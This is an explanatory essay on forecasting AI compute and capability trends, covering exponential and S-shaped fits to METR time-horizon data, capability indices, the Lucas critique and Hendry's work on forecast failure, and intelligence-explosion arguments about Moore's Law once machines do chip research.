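# Extrapolating AI compute and capability trends when the process behind them changes

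## What a trend is and what extending it assumes

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to a later date. It is one of the main methods for forecasting artificial intelligence (AI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which also rely on extended trends. The method needs no theory of why the quantity grows, so it takes little work and is hard to fudge. But it relies on the assumption, often unstated, that whatever produced the curve so far will carry on as before.

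### Exponential growth and its look-alikes

Most trends in AI forecasting are roughly exponential. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Forecasters usually describe the speed of growth by the doubling time, *d*. The formula is x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d), where x₀ is the starting value and t is the time elapsed. With a doubling time of one year, a quantity grows about 1,000-fold in ten years and a million-fold in twenty.

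METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates this length at around 50 minutes for the best models of early 2025, doubling about every seven months. A working month is 167 hours, or 200 times as long, which is a little under eight doublings. If that trend continues, those doublings take about four and a half years, and models reach month-long tasks in 2029. The paper gives a range of late 2028 to early 2031. Later models have been well ahead of that pace.

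Forecasters usually plot such data on a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and forecasters can extend it with a ruler. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, if a quantity is the product of two others, its slope is the sum of their slopes.

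Two other growth curves can look exponential over a short period. An S-shaped curve (also called "logistic" or "sigmoid") starts out almost exponential, then slows and flattens towards a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, and actual growth must stop following it before then. The invented figures below start at 1 and roughly double in the first year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100. In the hyperbolic column, each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

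| Year | Exponential | S-shaped | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 49 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | about 11,700 |

With ordinary measurement error, three years of data would not be enough to tell the columns apart. By year ten, the highest value is more than a hundred times the lowest.

This has already caused an argument over METR's data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to measurements running up to November 2025 and found that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, had passed in June 2025. They granted that the data alone could not rule out either shape. METR replied in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the left side of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in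 the data give very different ceilings. No plateau has appeared since. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a measured time horizon of a little over two hours; by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 measured 12 hours, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). Results from new models weakened the case for a plateau, which more curve-fitting on the old ones would not have done.

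### What AI forecasters measure

The oldest of these trends is Moore's Law. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wanted to know how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the fixed costs over more of them, but past some point too many chips come out defective. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the cheapest number at 50, doubling every year, and expected the doubling to last at least ten more years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. His forecast extended a line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Today the name usually means a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Related trends, which also describe hardware regardless of how it is used, include computation per dollar and computation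 per unit of energy (Koomey's law).

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is an input, so it doesn't directly measure how good the resulting model is. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Developers also make algorithmic progress, which means improving their methods so that they can reach the same capability with less compute.

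Capability measures are meant to capture what models can do. They are built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models get nearly everything right and scores no longer reflect further progress. Two measures are designed to remain useful for longer than any single benchmark.

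METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a second or so (picking which of four files probably holds a password) and the longest about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, had each model attempt the same ones, and fitted an S-curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

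A model's time horizon describes how hard a task is, and the model typically finishes several times faster than the human. METR found that on tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. The human in the comparison is also new to the project, like a contractor on the first day, so an eight-hour horizon represents less work than an experienced employee does in a day.

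The other measure is a capabilities index, one score that combines many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It rests on one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, even two models with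 no benchmark in common can be placed on the same scale. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has its own version, the AECI. It is built mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones.

The units of such an index are a convention. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that GPT-5's score on Epoch's scale went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch rescaled the index. The essay also notes that the choice of σ determines how large a step counts as one unit, so a straight line on the index does not show that capability itself grows at a steady rate. Ho and colleagues found that an index score C corresponds fairly closely to a time horizon proportional to exp(3.69 · C), which means the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units on their original scale. A straight line on a chart of the index therefore becomes a roughly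 exponential curve on a chart of time horizons, and whether AI progress "is exponential" depends on which measure is plotted.

### What lies behind a curve

All of these are surface trends, which are regularities between measured quantities, often one quantity against calendar time, stated without their causes (economists call them "reduced form"). Chips get denser because people make them denser, not because time passes. A trend's generating process is the people, money, machines, methods and incentives that produce it.

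Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows 4-fold a year because developers double their spending every year and a dollar buys twice as much computation every year. On a logarithmic plot, this growth is a straight line with a doubling time of six months, and after three years compute has grown 64-fold. Then investors refuse to pay more, and spending goes flat. Chips keep improving at the same rate as before, so compute now grows 2-fold a year, with a doubling time of twelve months. After three more years, compute is 512 times its starting level, while extending the old line would have predicted 4,096 times.

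Someone who knew about the two factors could have foreseen a problem. If spending on a single training run starts at $100 million and doubles every year, it reaches about $100 billion after ten years, which raises the question of who would pay for it. This problem isn't visible from the trend line alone. Epoch AI's analysis splits real training compute in a similar way, into the speed of the chips, their number and the length of the run.

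In the invented case the forecast fails because the inputs change. A forecast can also fail because the relation between inputs and output changes, so that the same effort produces more or less than it used to. Moore anticipated such a change in his own curve. Between 1959 and 1975, the number of components on the most complex chips grew about 65,000-fold. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided that growth into factors. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. Together these make 640, which leaves a factor of about 100 for what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways of filling the chip with working components instead of the isolation and wiring between them.

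Moore expected chips to go on getting larger and lines finer. But he expected cleverness in using chip area to contribute at most one more factor of four, because the newest memory chips had hardly any idle area left to fill. Without that contribution, the old rates of improvement in chip size and line width give just over nine doublings in sixteen years instead of sixteen, or one about every 21 months. Moore forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Extending the 1975 plot would not have produced that figure, because the plot was still a straight line at one doubling a year.

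The relation can also shift so that capability rises above the extrapolated trend. Ho and colleagues found that extending their index in September 2024 would have given slightly low forecasts for the following year, probably because developers were adopting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Finally, a measure of capability can stop working while capability keeps improving. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an upper bound of 60 hours because only a dozen or so tasks remained that the best models could not reliably do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and since May 2026 METR's chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Indices have the same weakness because they are made of benchmarks. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview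 (April 2026), Anthropic reported that most of the benchmarks in its index were too easy for the model, which left the model's score rather uncertain. On a single benchmark, this failure can look just like a slowdown because no score can exceed 100%.

A long, steady record doesn't show what kept a trend going, or whether that can continue. A research team of fixed size, working on problems of constant difficulty, might improve a technology by 40% a year. Another team might face harder problems each year and grow just fast enough to match that rate. Their curves would be identical, but if both teams stopped hiring, only the second team's progress would slow. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found that Moore's Law resembles the second case, because sustaining the two-year doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Ge and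 colleagues describe another way to get a smooth exponential, from a series of S-curves in which each new technique takes off as the last one levels out. Such growth lasts only as long as people keep finding new techniques.

A change in a trend's slope is no easier to interpret than a steady slope. When the AECI curved upward in the period leading up to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the slope alone did not show why, and interviewed the researchers involved.

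A regime change is a change in the process generating a trend that is large enough to alter the trend's level or slope. In economics, the Lucas critique holds that relations estimated under one regime may not hold under another, because people adapt their behaviour to the regime. The change under way in AI is unusual because AI systems now do part of the research that drives the trends in compute and capabilities. Forecasters need to know when a curve fitted to past data on AI compute or capabilities remains reliable after the underlying process changes, and what to rely on when it does not.

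## The Lucas critique in economics

Economists ran into this problem in the early 1970s, in their work on inflation and unemployment. They had built large econometric models, systems of equations with coefficients estimated from past data. They used these models to forecast the next few quarters, and also to compare policies by entering a proposed tax or a different rate of money growth into the equations. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that the models forecast well but that, even in principle, they provided no useful information about the effects of a new policy. Economists could measure every coefficient perfectly and still go wrong, because the new policy would change the coefficients.

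### The Phillips curve with numbers

The dispute was about the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Forecasting models had included some version of it since 1955, and many economists took it to mean that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation.

Suppose that the true relation, in percent, is

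unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

so that only surprise inflation matters. Lucas's explanation runs through firms with incomplete information. A firm sees the price of its own product go up, but it can't tell straight away whether customers want more of that product or all prices are rising. It guesses that the truth is a bit of both, so it produces more and takes on workers. If the firm had expected the general rise in prices, it would have had no reason to do either.

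Now suppose that inflation has wandered between 0% and 4% for decades and that people have always expected 2%. Unemployment was 7% in the years with no inflation, 6% in the years with 2% and 5% in the years with 4%. An economist who has no data on expectations will fit the line

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

and it will fit perfectly. At 6% inflation, the line gives 4% unemployment. The government likes the sound of that and raises inflation to 6% for good. If people close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year, this happens:

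| Year of 6% inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment on the old line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 4% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 4% | 5.75% |
| Eventually | 6% | 4% | 6% |

In the first year, the policy seems to work well and the fitted line seems accurate. Lucas noted that the actual Phillips curves of the time had a similar record. They roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but did not predict the shift in the curve that followed.

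The government ends up with 6% unemployment, as before, and three times the inflation. Now that people expect 6% inflation, the line is unemployment = 9 − 0.5 × inflation, so returning to 2% inflation would mean 8% unemployment until expectations come down. The 7 in the fitted line was 6 + 0.5 × the expected inflation rate, which was 2% when the line was fitted.

The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, firms respond only to the share of a surprise price rise that they attribute to their own market. If the variance of market-specific prices is 3 and the variance of the general price level is 1, that share is three-quarters. If an erratic policy raises the variance of the general price level to 9, the share falls to a quarter (3/12), and the same surprise moves output only a third as much.

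### The claim in symbols

The standard models had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in year t, x(t) stands for policy and other outside influences, θ is the list of parameters, and ε(t) stands for random shocks. Economists estimated θ from past data, then held it fixed while they tried out different future paths for x.

Lucas objected that θ reflects people's decisions, which depend on what they think will happen, including what they think the government will do. So he wrote policy as a rule, x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)), where λ contains the parameters of the rule and η(t) is a random departure from it. The economy then follows

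y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The only change is that θ has become θ(λ). A new policy rule changes both x and the parameters that turn x into results. Data gathered under the old rule λ₀ can be used to estimate θ(λ₀), but predicting results under a new rule λ₁ requires θ(λ₁). In the Phillips curve example, λ is the government's inflation target and θ is the intercept of the fitted line. Once people expect inflation to match the target, θ(λ) = 6 + 0.5λ, which is 7 for a 2% target and 9 for a 6% target.

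Lucas estimated how large the error could be for an investment tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bill. The leading study of such credits assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent. But governments often use them as temporary boosts, and a firm that expects a credit to end has a strong reason to buy now. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, Lucas found that a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise the desired stock of equipment about seven times as much as the permanent-credit assumption implied. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. These figures assume that firms adjust within a year. Lucas expected more realistic delays to shrink them somewhat, but the old method could still be off by a factor of several.

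Lucas also dismissed the hope that parameters would drift slowly enough for economists to ignore the problem for a few quarters. When the government imposes an income tax surcharge and says it is temporary, people immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income, because they see no reason to cut their living standards for a tax that won't last.

A popular illustration of the critique involves Fort Knox, the US gold depository. Nobody has ever robbed it, regardless of how much the government spent on guards. A statistician could conclude that guards have no effect on robberies and recommend firing them. But without guards, thieves would reconsider whether to rob it.

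### An old idea and a demanding remedy

Lucas presented little of this as new. He credited the economists Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman, and pointed to an earlier discussion by Jacob Marschak, after whom some economists name the critique instead. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had made the underlying point in the 1930s, using "autonomy" to mean the degree to which a relation continues to hold when other parts of the system change.

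Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, brought Frisch's idea into mainstream econometrics with the example of a car. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure very accurately how top speed depends on pressure on the throttle, and needs nothing more to hold a chosen speed. But this relation does not explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as something changes under the bonnet. The economist Tjalling Koopmans reasoned that a regularity in the data probably exists because some underlying structure exists and persists. Someone who knows the structure can therefore deduce the regularity, but Koopmans pointed out that knowing the regularity is not enough to deduce the structure.

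Economists responded to Lucas by modeling the structure itself. They start from preferences (what people want), technology (what firms can produce from given inputs) and constraints (what people can afford), and work out how people would behave under any given policy. They hope these three contain structural parameters, quantities that stay the same when policy, inputs or methods change. In the Phillips curve example, the 6 is structural, as is the 0.5 provided policy does not become more erratic, but the 7 is not.

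Such a model also needs an account of how people form expectations. The usual choice is rational expectations, the strong assumption that people's forecasts match the true probabilities, given the information they have. Even then, Lucas argued, outsiders can predict people's responses only if both groups share a view of what the policy is. That may be so for a well-understood rule, especially if past data show how behaviour varied under different rules. For a string of unannounced, improvised decisions, Lucas thought that no conceivable model could predict the responses. He had the same doubt about the actual tax credit that the US introduced in 1962, because it was so novel that economists would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to infer what rule firms thought they were facing.

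### Whether the effect shows up in data

The critique's logic is hard to fault, but for a long time economists found few equations that had broken down. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually no evidence that substantiated the critique, and many studies that went against it for particular equations.

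One influential test came from Carlo Favero and David Hendry in 1992. Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, explains its logic with a miniature economy. The price level depends on the money supply and on the price level that people expect next period. The central bank sets each period's money supply at a fraction μ of the last one, give or take a random shock. (All quantities are in logarithms.) If both influences on the price level have a weight of 0.5 and expectations are rational, then an economist who relates prices to last period's money supply will find a coefficient of

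0.5μ / (1 − 0.5μ)

This is about 0.82 when μ is 0.9, and 0.33 when μ is 0.5. So if the central bank switches from one value to the other, both the price equation and the bank's own rule should show a break. Favero and Hendry looked for both breaks in data on money. They found a break in the rule for supplying money, but the same equation described the demand for money throughout, even though it included expected inflation.

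Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested whether the coefficients in small models of US inflation and output held steady between 1966 and 1997, a period with several known changes at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The biggest was in October 1979, soon after Paul Volcker took charge. They tested a backward-looking model, the kind Lucas had attacked, in which inflation and output depended on their own past values. They also tested forward-looking models, the kind Lucas's followers recommended instead, in which inflation and output depended on what people expected.

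The backward-looking model passed the test for stable coefficients. If its coefficients had been the same before and after 1979, a difference as large as the measured one would occur by chance about 35% of the time. For the simplest forward-looking model, the chance was about one in a hundred trillion. The backward-looking equations also fitted the data far better. But when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for a break at an unknown date, they found signs of instability in every model, including the backward-looking one. They concluded that the critique is an empirical hypothesis. Whether an equation shifts depends on how much policy changes and how people actually form expectations, and theory alone can't determine either. They also warned that an equation that stayed stable through past policy changes may still fail under a new one.

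There are two good reasons not to read these results as a refutation. The first is that the tests were weak. In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) simulated an economy in which the critique was true by construction, and changed the central bank's behaviour about as much as the Federal Reserve changed its own around 1980. A standard test detected the break in the inflation and output equations at most 10% of the time. The test assumes that random errors are equally large before and after the break, but the policy change had also altered their size. Correcting for this made detection about five times as likely. They then applied a corrected test to US data from 1960 to 2005 and found breaks in the equations for output, inflation and the interest rate, all between 1980 and 1983.

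Farmer objects to how stable money demand is interpreted. In some economic models, many different outcomes are consistent with rational expectations, and people's beliefs help determine which one occurs. People can then keep the same forecasting rule when policy changes and still be right on average. If so, stable money demand would count against only those rational-expectations models that have a single possible outcome. Another explanation is that people use rules of thumb after a change and learn the new regime slowly. Farmer prefers the explanation with many outcomes, but the test result doesn't establish which is right, because a stable equation shows only that a relation survived a particular change.

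Together, the studies support a more modest claim than Lucas made. A change of regime can shift a fitted relation, but the shift may be anywhere from enormous to too small to detect, and a forecaster can't predict its size from the critique alone.

### Hendry on why forecasts fail

The Lucas critique may not be the usual reason economic forecasts go badly wrong. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, attributes systematic forecast failure mainly to changes in the average to which the variables tend to return. He split the error of a standard forecasting model into eight parts, including poor estimates, missing variables, inaccurate data and changed coefficients. Most of these make forecasts less precise without pushing them persistently in one direction.

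Suppose a quantity has an average of 10, and half of any gap between the quantity and its average closes each year. The correct model forecasts next year's value as 10 + 0.5 × (current value − 10). If the true coefficient then changes from 0.5 to −0.5 while the average stays at 10, the old model describes the dynamics wrongly, but its forecasts are too high about as often as they are too low. If instead the average rises to 14 and the coefficient stays at 0.5, the old model forecasts 12 once the quantity has settled at 14. That forecast is 2 too low, and the error will repeat every year the model is used.

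Changes that look harmless are also hard to detect. Hendry simulated a system of two variables and, halfway through 120 observations, reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients linking each year's values to the previous year's. Tests for a break detected the change in fewer than a quarter of the runs. This is a problem for policy advice because those coefficients determine how the economy responds to a policy, and a model estimated on data from both sides of the break can get even the direction of the response wrong.

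For forecasting, Hendry recommends rules that recover quickly after a shift. The simplest is to start from the latest observation and assume that the next change will equal the latest change. Say an index has risen by 2 points a year for a long time and then begins to rise by 5. Forecasts that extend the original line will be 3 points too low after one year, 6 after two and 9 after three. Restarting from the latest value each year, but still adding the old 2 points, keeps the error at 3. Forecasts from Hendry's rule are 3 points too low in the year of the change and correct from then on, even if the forecaster doesn't know why the index sped up.

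The rule has drawbacks. If last year's rise was unusually large by chance, the forecast for next year will be too high. When the random shocks are independent from year to year, the variance of the rule's error is twice that of a model that is still correct. The rule also cannot predict a shift that has not yet happened. Hendry cites a comparison of forecasting methods at Norway's central bank. Over a single horizon of twelve quarters, the bank's own causal model did well and a rule of this type did worst. When the researchers split the same period into three four-quarter forecasts, each with a fresh start, the rule came first more often than any other method.

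Hendry argues against Lucas that sensible people know they can't foresee sudden shifts, so they will use robust forecasting rules of this kind themselves. Such a rule stays the same when policy changes, even though its forecasts change, so an equation that describes the behaviour of people who use it need not change either.

The two accounts are closer than Hendry's conclusion suggests. In the Phillips curve example, people revised their expectations, as Lucas supposed, and this raised the intercept from 7 to 9, which is a shift in an average level. Hendry allows that changes in behaviour might cause such shifts. Estrella and Fuhrer found that shifted intercepts explained all of the failure of their simplest forward-looking model. Lucas had also described forecasters doing roughly what Hendry recommends. When an equation had been overpredicting for several quarters, they lowered its intercept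 by the average miss, and their adjusted forecasts beat those from the published equations. Lucas inferred that the parameters were drifting. If they drift at random, the drift accumulates over the years, so a method that works well a quarter ahead can be worthless for the long run.

Hendry and Lucas also agree on the value of precedent, though they use opposite examples. Hendry's is the demand for money in the United Kingdom, which shifted during the First World War. Economists who had measured that shift found that it matched the one needed for the Second. A forecaster with such a precedent can estimate the size of a break. Lucas's example is the tax credit of 1962, which had no precedent.

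### A narrow critique and a wide one

Not every forecast needs a structural model. If the rule stays at λ₀, then θ(λ₀) is the correct parameter, and it is the one that past data let us estimate. In the Phillips curve example, the line with the 7 in it gives perfect forecasts as long as people keep expecting 2% inflation. The economist can use it without knowing about expectations, just as Haavelmo's driver can hold a steady speed without knowing how an engine works. Lucas wrote that his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting.

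Economists often concede that the Lucas critique doesn't apply to people who only forecast. *Lucas Critique upside down* (Waldmann, 2015) describes the reasoning, which is that someone with no power over the economy can't disturb its parameters. Waldmann only partly accepts this, because a forecaster with little data has to impose assumptions anyway, and even false ones can reduce the error. A simpler problem is that somebody other than the forecaster may change the regime. When the Federal Reserve changed its policy in 1979, the effect on an equation's accuracy was the same whether or not the person using it worked there.

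Economists use the name "Lucas critique" for two claims of different strength. The narrow claim is that people revise their forecasts when policy changes, and so behave differently. According to *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, Lucas objected that standard practice let policy rules change but did not let expectations respond. The wide claim is that any relation that is not structural may shift when the process behind it changes, for whatever reason. Waldmann's short version makes the wide claim, since it relies on estimated coefficients typically not being laws of nature. Haavelmo's car also illustrates the wide claim, because its engine has no expectations, but a worn part will still ruin the relation between throttle and speed.

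In *The Lucas Critique*, the economist J. W. Mason doubts that people in an economy must be able to foresee whatever an analyst can. For instance, owners of an asset that has gone up in price will sell it for more if they have a convincing story about why it will keep rising, and believing the story helps. Markets may then reward persuasive beliefs over accurate ones, and patterns can persist without the people involved anticipating them. This is a fair objection to the narrow critique, which requires people to notice the new regime, but it doesn't apply to the wide one.

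The wide version of the critique is mostly the one that applies to technology trends. Transistors have no expectations that could change with research budgets, but a curve of transistor counts against calendar time can still shift because it is a surface trend, not a structural relation. In a footnote, Lucas described technological change as a source of drifting parameters separate from his own mechanism, one that a random walk (a series of unpredictable steps) probably captures well. The narrow version still applies to some extent where expectations influence technology, as when chip firms plan their investments around the pace of progress they expect.

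The Lucas critique supports weaker conclusions about technology trends than about economic policy. In the Phillips curve example, the theory of expectations gives the direction and size of the shift, which is half a point on the intercept for each extra point of expected inflation. It also explains why a shift has to happen, since people who ignored the new policy would keep making the same costly mistake. The wider version of the critique has no comparable theory behind it. A change in the process behind a technology trend might speed the trend up, slow it down or leave it where it was, and finding out which takes a causal model of that technology. Critics of forecasts that extend Moore's Law past the arrival of machine researchers therefore need such a model to conclude anything stronger than that the old doubling time may no longer hold.

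## Moore's Law once machines do the research

The best-known attempt to supply such a model grew out of a question about a chart. In 2001, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had a graph on which Moore's Law ran on through three future milestones: a $1,000 computer as powerful as a human brain, one a thousand times as powerful, and one a billion times as powerful. All of them lay on the historical trend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked Kurzweil whether it made sense to extend a pace set by human engineers into a world containing minds with a billion times as much computing power. ("Moore's Law" in this debate loosely means that computing speed, or computation per dollar, doubles about every 18 months.)

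Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalls Kurzweil saying that machine superintelligence was exactly what would provide the fuel for Moore's Law to continue. Yudkowsky took this to mean that Kurzweil treated the curve as basic and expected superintelligence to take whatever form would keep the curve on track. One argument for treating the curve as basic, which Kurzweil did not make at the time, is that Moore's Law had lasted through many generations and several kinds of hardware, while nobody had any experience of superintelligence.

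Yudkowsky cautions that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed position since. Kurzweil's published views were already more complex than the reply. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), an essay from January of the same year, says that scientists who were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour. It also says that the doubling time for computation per dollar had been getting shorter. Computation per dollar doubled every three years until 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001, according to the essay.

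Kurzweil's numerical forecasts allow for much less acceleration than that remark about scientists suggests. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (Kurzweil, 2005) fitted a formula to twentieth-century machines and extended it to the middle of the twenty-first century. According to the formula, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain around 2023, when the doubling time is about 11 months, and of a billion brains around 2046, when the doubling time is about 8 months. The doubling time falls by only about three months, even though the research behind the later doublings could draw on vastly more thinking.

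### The argument and its premises

Yudkowsky's alternative is that there is an underlying difficulty curve, which describes how much knowledge and manufacturing skill each better chip requires. Human engineers have been climbing it by thinking, experimenting and building tools. Moore's Law records how fast they climbed. The argument then has three premises:

1. Progress in chips depends on the work of researchers, not on the passage of calendar time.
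2. Researchers who ran on computers would think faster as chips improved.
3. Chips would not happen to become harder to improve at that very moment, by just enough to cancel the extra speed.

If all three are true, progress rises above the old curve. Yudkowsky presents this as an application of the Lucas critique. The doubling time in calendar months is a surface trend, while the doubling time in months of researchers' work is meant to be closer to a structural parameter.

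Past data can't show whether the stable doubling time for chips is 18 months of calendar time or 18 months of researchers' subjective time. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, points out that human brains run at a constant speed, so subjective time and calendar time have always advanced together. The economist in the Phillips curve example had the same problem, because expected inflation never changed over the period the data covered.

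Yudkowsky uses an extreme case to show why the choice matters. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so it should be physically possible for a mind to think a million times as fast as a human does. Such a mind would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. If minds like this designed chips, the calendar version of Moore's Law would imply that they would spend about one and a half million years of thought on the next doubling.

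The extreme case makes the calendar version hard to believe, but progress could still follow the calendar if companies choose the pace. Kurzweil's 2001 essay mentions the view of Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, that Moore's Law is "a set of industry expectations and goals". Yudkowsky allows that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet an expected rate of improvement, which would have hidden any irregularity in the difficulty curve. In that case, a chip maker with faster researchers could employ fewer of them and keep to the schedule. But according to the narrow Lucas critique, such expectations will change. A competitor with the same fast researchers could beat the schedule, and customers would have good reason to pay for the faster progress if their thinking speed depended on their chips.

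### Adding up the doublings

The simplest calculation has the researchers move to new chips each time computing speed has doubled. The first doubling takes 18 months. They now think twice as fast, so the next 18 months of research takes them 9 calendar months, the next 4.5, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36

There are infinitely many terms, but the total is only 36 months, at which point computing speed is infinite.

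In the continuous version, researchers benefit from every small improvement as soon as it occurs. Let y be the amount of time that the researchers have experienced and t the calendar time. If computing speed grows exponentially with y, then in suitable units it equals e^y. Computing speed is also the rate at which researchers' time passes, so

dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −log(c − t), where c is a constant, and the speed is 1/(c − t). Speed therefore grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity when t = c. If speed starts at 1, then c is 1. One unit of time is how long speed would take to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72, under the old trend. With an 18-month doubling time, that is 18/0.693, or about 26 months.

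| Computing speed | Old trend | New chips after each doubling | Continuous improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 months | 18 months | 13 months |
| 4 times | 36 | 27 | 19.5 |
| 8 times | 54 | 31.5 | 22.7 |
| 16 times | 72 | 33.75 | 24.3 |
| 1,024 times | 180 | 35.96 | 25.94 |
| Infinite | never | 36 | 26 |

The totals differ because researchers in the stepwise version run on their original chips for all of the first 18 months. With continuous improvement, they speed up along the way and finish the first doubling in 13 months. Every later doubling takes less time by the same proportion, so the whole process takes 72% as long.

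Yudkowsky has never offered either total as a forecast. An early version of the scenario, with two-year doublings and infinity after four years, appeared on a futurist mailing list in 1996. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computer power does not equal smartness and that the argument needed more detail. Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) described the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback and said that nothing justified an endless run of 18-month doublings. The 2008 version assumes that the whole economy, including customers and investors, runs on its own chips and that robots speed up to match, which Yudkowsky calls "not the tiniest bit realistic". In 2013 he claimed only that the old Moore's Law should be far below the new one, and said that physical limits would stop the new curve and that it might never look even roughly hyperbolic.

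The method also works if Moore's Law eventually ends. Under any forecast of chip development, if R(y) is the computing speed that researchers reach after y years of work, then dy/dt = R(y) describes their progress over calendar time t once they run on those chips. In Yudkowsky's example, progress stagnates for ten years. Researchers running 1,000 times as fast as humans would still experience all ten years, but less than four days would pass on the calendar.

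The roboticist Hans Moravec had already derived this equation from two assumptions: that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing speed, and that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) called the first assumption "surely too optimistic", since new ideas often replace old ones or dilute their effect. But the formula still reached infinity in finite time under a much weaker assumption, that computing power grew only as the square of knowledge. If computing power was proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential.

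How soon the formula reaches infinity depends heavily on other factors, such as spending. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in which society buys machine researchers. Their number grows as computing gets cheaper, and the price of computing falls faster as the research community grows. The price halves every four years at first. If annual spending would buy, at starting prices, as many machine researchers as there are humans in the field, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes more than 21 years.

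### Difficulty that rises in step

Kurzweil suggested in his impromptu answer that Moore's Law might get harder to sustain at the same rate as superintelligence got better at solving problems, in which case the old curve would still hold.

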